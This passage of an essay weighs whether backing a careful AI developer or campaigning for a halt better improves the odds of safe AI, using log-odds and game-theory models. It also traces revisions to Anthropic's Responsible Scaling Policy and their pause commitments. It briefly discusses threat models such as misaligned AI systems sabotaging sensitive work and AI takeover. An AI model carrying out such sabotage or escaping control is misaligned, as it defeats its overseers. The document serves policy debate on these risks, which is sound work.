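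Plotted against effort, the chance of success therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p), so a small addition d to the log-odds raises p by about

p(1 − p)d

| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds | Effect of adding 0.1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.9 | +0.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | +0.9 |
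| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | +3.9 | +0.2 |

Nobody has shown that safety effort on AI follows this curve, but it is a reasonable guess for a problem where many things have to go right. It at least avoids the mistake of assuming that a given amount of effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, whatever the starting chance.

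### What supporting the careful developer is worth

Suppose that whoever leads when the dangerous systems arrive determines how things turn out, and that the careful developer's lead would make the log-odds of success higher by d than a rival's would. The overall chance p then lies roughly midway between the two developers' chances. Support raises the careful developer's chance of leading by D, which adds Dd to the log-odds on average. It also speeds up the whole field, leaving less time for alignment research, and this costs a. The gain from support is then about

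p(1 − p)(Dd − a)

Let D be 0.1, d be 0.5 and a be 0.02. A D of 0.1 means the careful developer is ten percentage points more likely to lead. That is far more than one engineer or customer could achieve, so it's best to imagine a large bloc of researchers, donors and customers acting together. With a d of 0.5, if p is 50%, the careful developer would succeed about 56% of the time and its rival 44%. If p is 10%, their chances are about 12.5% and 8%.

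With these numbers, Dd is 0.05 and the net effect on the log-odds is +0.03. Support raises the chance of success by 0.75 percentage points if p is 50%, 0.27 points if p is 10%, and 0.06 points if p is 2%. The gain shrinks as p falls but stays positive.

Whether support helps or harms depends only on whether Dd is larger than a. If d were 0.2, the benefit of better leadership would cancel the harm from speed, and support would have no net effect at any p. If d were lower still, support would do harm at every p, and the most harm at 50%. A pessimist who says that Anthropic makes things worse therefore has to argue from speed and relative safety, where the evidence is weak either way, because pessimism alone doesn't support that conclusion.

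### Adding the chance of a halt

The pessimist's case improves once there is an alternative. Opposition could mean turning down jobs, campaigning against the company or lobbying for a ban. Suppose it raises the chance that governments or developers halt the race by h, and that a halt leads to eventual success with probability R. In the cases where the halt happens, it replaces a chance p with a chance R, so opposition is worth

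h(R − p)

Let h be 0.005, or half a percentage point, and R be 0.6.

| Chance of success without a halt (p) | Gain from support | Gain from opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 percentage points | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Supporting the careful developer is much better than a halt if alignment has a 50% chance of success, slightly better at 10% and much worse at 2%. The two options are equal at about 9.3%. Below that point, alignment is so unlikely to succeed that the developer's care can't help enough, while a halt replaces an attempt that is very likely to fail with a 60% chance.

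When p is small, the crossover is close to hR/(Dd − a), which here gives 10%. The size of the bloc doesn't change this ratio, so an engineer with a ten-thousandth of the bloc's effect on D, a and h faces the same crossover. The crossover does depend on the relative sizes of these effects. A gifted researcher may have an unusually large effect on which company leads, while a famous scientist or a senior employee who resigns publicly may have an unusually large effect on the chance of a halt. These people could be right to choose differently even if they share the same p.

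Amodei's two objections to a pause correspond to two of these inputs. If a pause is infeasible, h is close to zero. If it is undesirable, R is no higher than p, or the benefits lost in the meantime are too great. Zvi wants him to answer the essayist Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. A clear answer would show which objection his position depends on. Evidence that governments are willing to agree to a universal pause should change his mind if he thinks such a pause would be good but unattainable, but not if he thinks it would be bad anyway.

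### Which inputs matter most

The table gives the value of p below which opposition beats support, for different values of h and R, with the other inputs unchanged.

| | R = 0.3 | R = 0.6 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.001 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| h = 0.005 | 4.5% | 9.3% | 15% |
| h = 0.02 | 13% | 29% | 53% |

A person who thinks opposition has a one in a thousand chance of producing a halt should support the careful developer unless alignment is almost hopeless. If the chance is one in fifty and a halt would very probably end well, even someone who thinks the race has a 50% chance of ending well should oppose the developer. R can't exceed 1, so disagreement about it can move the crossover only by a limited amount, whereas estimates of h could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

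People disagree about the sign of h. Alexander argues against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which tells companies and their staff to stop regardless of what others do. According to Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be the best outcome but expects it to fail. He thinks that in most scenarios where humanity survives, careful companies do good alignment work under pressure. He believes SURA would wreck that fallback and might make a global pause less likely too. Zvi replies that extreme versions could have these effects, but that on the margin people who quit and raise the alarm help the campaign for a pause and may also help the fallback.

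Zvi is probably right that h is positive for public resignations. Jacob Coxon's was widely covered in September 2026, and within a week Amodei had published his first call to slow the industry down, although the summer's break-ins had already made the subject hard to avoid. A call to slow down is still far from a halt, and nobody has a good method for estimating how much closer one resignation brings us to one.

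Dd − a matters about as much as h. It is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so a modest change in either can have a large effect. If a, the harm from speed, were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the crossover would rise from 9.3% to 24%. If it were 0.05, support would have no benefit, and opposition would be better for anyone who thinks a halt would improve the odds at all. Much of the argument about how doomed humanity is could therefore be about acceleration, which is at least somewhat easier to study.

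Uncertainty about p also changes the answer. Someone might think there is a three in four chance that p is 2% and a one in four chance that it is 50%. Taken alone, their best guess of 2% would favour opposition by nearly five to one. But support does almost all of its good if p is 50%, and averaging over the two cases gives each option about 0.23 points. On these numbers, a pessimist who is less than three-quarters sure that p is 2% should support the careful developer.

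Yudkowsky has recommended a different goal. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, his 2022 position was that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise the log-odds of its survival. If people took that literally, the factor p(1 − p) would disappear, and a fivefold increase in the odds of survival would count equally whether they started at one to a million or at even. This may be a good attitude for researchers who would otherwise give up or drift into wishful thinking, though *Don't die with dignity* describes it as demotivating. But it's a poor way to choose between two strategies, because people's lives depend on the probability of survival, not on its log-odds.

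### Where the calculation could mislead

A critic may object that being slightly safer is worth nothing. A bridge with 60% of the strength it needs falls down, just like one with 50%. Yudkowsky's security expert holds something like this view. She says that a careful version of a new kind of system takes at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less, and she calls that a very optimistic lower bound. She also thinks that an adviser with security skills but little authority can't rescue a project whose leaders lack those skills. If building aligned AI is similar, a developer with a lead of a few months doesn't have even the minimum extra time, and d is zero.

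The objection is weaker for anyone who is unsure where the minimum lies. A developer that takes a little more care than its rival succeeds where the rival fails only if the minimum falls between their levels of care. That is quite likely if the minimum is probably close to present practice, and very unlikely if it is almost certainly far above it. If a person's uncertainty about the minimum follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, their estimated chance of success rises with care along exactly the log-odds curve. So the threshold view and the gradual view can give the same answer. The objection is decisive only for people who are confident that the required care is well beyond what any developer will attempt, and they already put p close to zero.

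A separate worry is that d may be smaller than it appears, because Anthropic's visible advantages, such as better governance, may not reflect the kind of care that matters here.

R may also depend on p. The calculation assumed a 60% chance of success after a halt, however hard alignment is. But if alignment is so hard that the race has a 2% chance of ending well, a few extra years might not help much either. Suppose a halt multiplies the odds of success by 13.5, which is what it takes to turn 10% into 60%. Then R is 93% when p is 50%, and 22% when p is 2%. The crossover only falls from 9.3% to 8.7%. Opposition is still better at 2%, but by 0.10 points to 0.06, so the most pessimistic people have much less reason to care which side they choose.

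With the same change, support is the better choice at every value of p if a halt multiplies the odds of success by less than seven, so pessimism cannot justify opposition on these numbers. The result depends on how much a halt would improve the odds compared with how much a better leader would. A two-year pause during which companies carried on much as before might not reach a factor of seven. A halt lasting decades, in which researchers could give up current training methods for something easier to align, might exceed it many times over. People who say that R is high usually have the longer halt in mind, but it is much easier to imagine governments agreeing to the shorter one.

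Finally, even if alignment succeeds, the outcome depends on who controls the AI. An AI system that reliably does what its developer intends could help that developer, or a government, take power over everyone else. Suppose the world would be 10% better with the careful developer in charge of aligned AI than with its rival. Support would then gain 0.1 × 0.1 × p on top of its effect on alignment. At p = 90% this gain is 0.9 points, more than three times the 0.27 points from alignment. At p = 10% it is only 0.1 points. So the more optimistic someone is about alignment, the more their choice of developer should depend on what the developer would do with the power.

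That consideration can count against Anthropic as easily as for it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares Alexander's fallback plan, in which good companies rush ahead to have time for safety work, with the openly nationalistic plans of some American technologists. He thinks Alexander's plan is much better intentioned but basically the same. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to get there before the bad guys.

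If he is right, the difference in value between leaders is smaller than supporters of the careful developer assume. Zvi adds that nobody has a good plan for what to do even with an aligned superintelligence, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one without a plan. For someone who agrees, a halt would also give people time to work out what they want, a benefit that R leaves out.

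### Where people place the difficulty

Few people state a value of p, and those who do rarely mean the same thing by it. But people's published views are enough to rank them roughly by how likely they think alignment is to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give alignment the lowest chance of success. They argued in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. As Zvi describes their reasoning, alignment requires hitting a very precise target on the first try while avoiding a long list of lethal problems, and AI systems asked to do the research will miss key elements. Someone who accepts this puts p at a few per cent at most, and opposes every frontier developer unless they also think a halt is nearly impossible.

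Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is not far above them. He told Alexander that it was "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander had said that a really good version of his fallback plan has at least a 90% chance of working, and had put his unconditional probability of doom at 25%. If all of that 25% comes from failed alignment, his p is 75%, and good execution triples the odds of success from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. The same tripling would take someone who starts at 5% to only 14%. So Habryka might agree with Alexander about how good the plan is and still find it absurd.

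Alexander's support for careful companies fits his estimate of a 75% chance that alignment succeeds. At that chance, the bloc's support is worth 0.56 points, while its opposition would be worth only 0.10 even if a halt were 95% likely to end well. He can prefer a global pause to everything else and still think that campaigning for unilateral stops is a mistake.

Zvi declines to put a number on the chance that alignment succeeds under race conditions. He sees several ways to reach a 90% chance of doom. The companies' approach may not work, they may carry out a workable approach badly, or they may succeed and then do something ruinous with the result. He respects people who find alignment under these conditions almost hopeless but isn't fully convinced by them, and he thinks it could be difficult but "super doable". By the calculation above, that much uncertainty tends to favour keeping a careful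 developer in the race. Zvi still leans towards stopping, partly because he expects more from a campaign than Alexander does and partly because he thinks it is wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* when it appeared in early 2026. He thought it implied that Anthropic had the problem under control and could proceed without unreasonable risk if it held a small lead. He disagreed, and considered it unhealthy for a company to give that impression if it believed the risk would be very high even with the lead. He therefore seems to put p well below Alexander's figure, or to think that a small lead would reduce the risk only a little. Either belief would lead him to the same view of Anthropic's plan, but not to the same view of safety work in general.

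The views of Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, are less clear. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that, after METR's study of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, Christiano said there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". This is mainly a statement about timing. "Material" could mean 2% or 20%, and either is compatible with thinking that alignment will probably succeed. Short timelines lower the chance that anyone can arrange a halt soon enough, which reduces h, but they may also make governments more willing to try.

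### Anthropic's own view of the difficulty

Anthropic's March 2023 statement on AI safety was structured much like this calculation. It described a range of scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe, and the company acknowledged that its own work would then matter less. In the intermediate one, where p(1 − p) is largest, catastrophe is possible but a lot of scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. The company's main contribution would then be to find safer ways to train AI and spread them.

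In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic said its role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques couldn't prevent a catastrophe, and to sound the alarm so that institutions could stop dangerous AI from being built. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, people might concentrate on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. The company would then switch from raising the odds of its own success to raising h. It also said it should always act as though it might be in one of these bad scenarios until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

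The weakness of the 2023 statement was that it did not make clear what evidence would show which scenario the company was in. The company's leaders and staff now give quite different impressions. In July 2025 Amodei said that he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that developers would be unable to control the technology. His later claim that good choices can make the risks very small implies that p is close to 1 if people choose well.

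His colleagues sounded more worried in September 2026. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes a post in which Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, which is still compatible with a p as high as nearly 90%. Another employee, Samuel Marks, said that the more senior people at AI developers are, the more concerned they tend to be. If that is true of Anthropic, its public optimism is a poor guide to what its leadership believes.

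Both impressions could be accurate, because Amodei is describing what good choices could achieve and Hubinger is describing where the research stands. Amodei also wrote in early 2026 that there was a decent chance that much more drastic action would eventually be needed, but that only stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger would justify it. Switching to the pessimistic plan therefore remains possible in principle, but the evidence may arrive late. If a developer's p fell from 50% to 5% only a few months before the dangerous systems arrived, its beliefs would be right, but a halt would be hardest to arrange at that point. A campaign for a halt that began years earlier might have succeeded.

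### Verdicts that do not follow from the difficulty

People's opinions of Anthropic are not a reliable guide to their estimates of p. Soares signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, but so did people known for wanting faster progress, such as Verdon and the programmer George Hotz.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, which is the premise that makes p important. He is still angry at Anthropic and OpenAI for giving powerful hacking tools to agents that run for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop work on these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue, and he welcomes a proposed boycott of their consumer products. Someone who thinks p is 99% could accept all of this, or could hold that no company may gamble with other people's lives whatever the expected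 outcome.

Geoffrey Irving, who also signed the statement, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that the calculation's two options aren't exclusive. He argues that a company could stop its capability research, move staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if no other company followed. If so, the company might raise the chance of a wider halt without much reducing its own chance of leading. Whether that would work depends on how long it could wait and what its rivals did meanwhile.

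Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, takes a similar position, which is unexpected given his pessimism. He is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*". In the terms used here, he is asking the careful developer to use its position to raise h.

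On these numbers, he is right over a wide range of p. A leading company that said publicly that nobody could build the next systems safely, and asked governments to stop everyone including itself, would probably affect the chance of a halt far more than its opponents could. If it raised that chance by five percentage points, with R at 0.6, the gain would be 2.5 points at p = 10%, about nine times the gain from the bloc's support. At p = 50% the gain would be 0.5 points, somewhat less than the gain from support, but the company might be able to get most of both. A supporter who expects Anthropic to do this if things look bad has a much stronger case than one who only expects it to be more careful than OpenAI. But the first supporter is relying on a company whose chief executive calls a pause undesirable.

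## How Anthropic's scaling policy moved from an absolute to a relative promise

People who support Anthropic because they expect it to stop if things look bad can check that expectation against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026. Over those revisions, its promise to keep risk at an acceptable level came to depend mostly on what competitors do.

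### The 2023 promise

Anthropic built the first version from if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

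This was an absolute standard, but it set no numerical limit on risk. In practice, "acceptable" meant whatever risk remained after Anthropic adopted the safeguards on its own list. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so the promise was vaguest for the most dangerous systems.

Anthropic could also change what its standards required. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month. The company explained that the main dangers at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, or from sabotage by the model itself, rather than from the few employees able to steal one. That reason is sensible, but a company could also narrow a standard simply because it was too hard to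 meet.

In October 2024 Anthropic also added the policy's competitor clause, in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

### What changed in February 2026

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic wrote that its old policy had aimed for acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now argued that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen,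 but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both as they stood in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
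| Models that help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that can stand in for world-leading experts in developing new weapons | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires security against state-level thieves |
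| Misaligned systems with access to sensitive work | Report on their abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Systems that automate AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse critical development work, test alignment and safeguards, and publish the results | Make strong arguments that users, company insiders and the systems themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

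Anthropic's recommendations require a result, while its own plans mostly commit it to doing work. A developer could carry out every plan in the last row and still be unable to argue that its systems were safe. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet its recommendations for known weapons and misaligned systems. It states no such expectation for new weapons. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk, which is a relative standard.

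Anthropic kept an absolute standard for describing risk. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and it has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. It can still carry on after publishing such a finding. Anthropic has to explain in each report whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy no longer has an upper limit on risk, like HSE's, that benefits can't normally override.

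### When Anthropic has to delay

Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", lists three situations in which Anthropic must respond to what its rivals are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
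| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

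The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a substantial reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling is a demanding condition, because if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

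The old policy also had a lower threshold. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and its Risk Reports continue that analysis, so the public did not lose the information. But the company no longer has to conclude that the risk is acceptable before it continues.

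The July revision narrowed the remaining threshold. If AI made research dramatically faster but other factors kept overall progress steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might then continue instead of accelerating.

Anthropic never defines a "significant lead", and the promise lapses when the company stops believing that it has one. The lead also limits how long the promised delay can last. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers anything under two months insignificant. If its rivals keep going, the delay can last four months at most. If the safety problem takes two years to solve, the promise lapses long before Anthropic has the argument it was waiting for.

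The case in which competitors have strong safety measures is even harder to establish, because doubt about a single rival is enough to rule it out. If there were four relevant rivals and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

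Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for being roughly level with a rival that has weak safeguards, but it does not promise to delay in that situation. It may already be there. Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's October study that Anthropic had reached "dramatic acceleration", and OpenAI had roughly caught up by mid-November. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index had found that no leading developer had an explicit strategy for controlling far more capable systems. If all of this is right, Anthropic has the kind of model the appendix covers, but neither promise to delay applies.

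In April the company added that the appendix does not prevent it from taking other precautions and that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It explained that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. But every developer has that freedom, and the old policy mattered because Anthropic had promised to pause.

### The defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in his own name. He had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, and he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal of them. He wanted the policies to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, give governments tested rules to adopt, and build agreement about the dangers. METR's first proposal suggested that companies keep some flexibility in case others rushed ahead. But a company using that flexibility was supposed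 to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky says he would tone that language down today.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when its demands were ambitious but achievable. It got many departments to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But many people understood the policy's later levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models almost as severely. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) cited a judgement by the RAND research institute that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

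According to Williams and Freund, this gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly changing the promise was more honest than loosening the definitions.

The thresholds also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models eventually passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such trials finished. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was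 high. A pause based on such evidence would not have been very persuasive.

The weakness in this defence is that the old policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't build the safeguards. The difficulty of building them is therefore a reason to drop the promise only if pausing would do more harm than good, as Karnofsky believes it would. So the case for the change depends on the collective action argument, which requires Anthropic to be significantly safer than the companies that would overtake it. One commenter on Karnofsky's defence pointed out that a company's caution isn't permanent. A developer that speeds up to keep pace with a careless one becomes less cautious, which weakens its reason for staying ahead.

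### Whether the old promise was unconditional

Several readers of Karnofsky's defence thought that Anthropic had broken its word. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Others said that people had made career decisions relying on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so his account of its intentions is not independent, but readers can check most of the dispute against the published policies.

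Those policies mostly support the readers who thought the promise applied whatever other developers did. The opening paragraph of version 2.2 describes a public commitment without mentioning competitors, and the exception is in a footnote. Anthropic's own account of the old policy in version 3.0 also leaves out the exception, so the company can hardly blame outsiders for reading the promise that way. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it.

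Karnofsky is right that flexibility was part of the idea from the start. In an essay that critics quoted against him, he defined these promises as commitments to delay AI if necessary until safeguards were ready, but further on he suggested escape clauses for when a less careful rival was close behind. However, these caveats were much less visible than the promise.

Defenders also say that Anthropic has not lowered any of its existing safeguards. The policy supports this for ASL-3, which the company still promises to maintain. But version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers without explaining why, and Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert team with moderate resources. Since May, it must be able to stand in for one of a small number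 of world-leading specialists, which fewer models will do, but the threshold covers a wider range of weapons because they no longer have to be far worse than COVID-19.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, it can therefore continue without the stronger safeguards, whereas the old policy required it to keep them.

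Williams and Freund were somewhat negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting such a risk in an official report won't cause the scandal that breaking the promise would have. They also worry that other companies will copy the change without publishing similar reports. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they consider the loss small and value the extra transparency, especially about models used only inside the company. Someone who thought there was a real chance of a pause should consider the loss much larger.

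They also argue that keeping the old promise and invoking the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk. Version 3.0 leaves that temptation in place, because Anthropic can still justify continuing by comparing itself with its competitors. But it makes the comparison more visible by requiring the company to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. The company must also report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

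Williams and Freund think that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the collective action problem. They think it also could have made more promises without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

### What to ask of any pause promise

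The first thing to look for in any developer's policy is the trigger, meaning the situation in which the company would have to stop. A trigger is weak if the company could plausibly deny that the situation had arisen. Anthropic's old triggers depended on ambiguous tests of its own models. Its new ones also depend on competitors' unreleased models, about which it knows less. It also matters what happens if a company breaks its unconditional promises. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain even the safeguards it still guarantees.

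Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, normally hear about these decisions afterwards. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a check, but Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for it. In version 3.0 Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has promised the report to at least 200 employees instead, citing confidentiality and the company's growth.

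It matters how much it would cost the company to keep its promise. Alongside the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that matched its outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. So a non-binding goal can produce useful work, but this one helped the company release models and didn't require it to hold one back. Pausing is much more expensive. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses month-long training pause, AI security breaches in IPO filing*. A pause would probably cost Anthropic most when a careless rival was level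 with it, and the policy doesn't require a pause in that case.

Finally, a reader should check how the company can change the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. One critic of version 3.0 argued that a promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. That goes slightly too far, because a public record makes a retreat embarrassing, but the prospect of embarrassment did not prevent this one, for which Anthropic took a lot of criticism. A notice period of several months would at least give employees, customers and legislators time to respond while the old promise still applied.

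## Designing a pause that depends on what competitors do

Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to a delay when a careless rival is level with it, on the reasoning that stopping alone would let the rival set the pace. That doesn't apply if the rival stops too. Suppose each company needs two more years of safety research to show that its next system meets the safety standard. If both stop for two years, both can do the research without falling behind, so by pausing together they may meet a standard that neither could meet alone.

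Stopping unilaterally can backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries racing towards AI that surpasses the best human experts. In the model, some domestic safety rules made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the total risk, because the follower caught up late in the race, when the systems were most dangerous.

### Two payoff tables

Each of two companies can pause or race. The table gives the result for one company, on a scale where higher is better.

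| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the other company pauses. Pausing is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is above 50%. Both companies want a joint pause, and each will race only if it doubts the other will pause. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A promise to pause solves it if both companies believe it, because neither gains by breaking it.

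Now suppose racing alone is worth 4, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is always 1 more than pausing. Each company therefore races no matter how much it trusts the other, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause can't solve it without enforcement. A penalty for racing would work if it were greater than 1.

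Inspection can have the same effect. Suppose a company that pauses has a chance c of catching a cheating rival early enough to restart, so that both race and get 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3c, which is less than 3 if c is above one in three. If c is two in three, cheating is worth only 2, and the companies are back in a trust dilemma. The honest company also loses less when its rival cheats, so it should pause if the other is more than 25% likely to do so, rather than 50%.

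### Which table fits AI

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers increasingly saw a need to slow down but that none could risk doing so alone. The same is true in both tables, where pausing alone is worth 0. The tables differ in whether a company would still race if it were certain that the others had stopped.

Some people think the prize for winning the AI race is enormous, which implies that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than claimed, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites two earlier papers that call the race a trust dilemma, because a winner who loses control of the technology gains nothing. It also stresses the size of the lead.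 A company in front can pause from a position of strength, while one behind is tempted to cut corners, so two rivals may face different payoffs.

Developers can be tempted to be unsafe even when everyone would do better by being careful. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does, but unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of keeping them. Both players therefore do better by being safe once the risk exceeds 13%.

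Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when profit-seeking companies would slow down by themselves. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Progress raises a company's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If λ measures the danger of racing, there are three cases:

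- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, either racing or keeping pace with safety research is stable.
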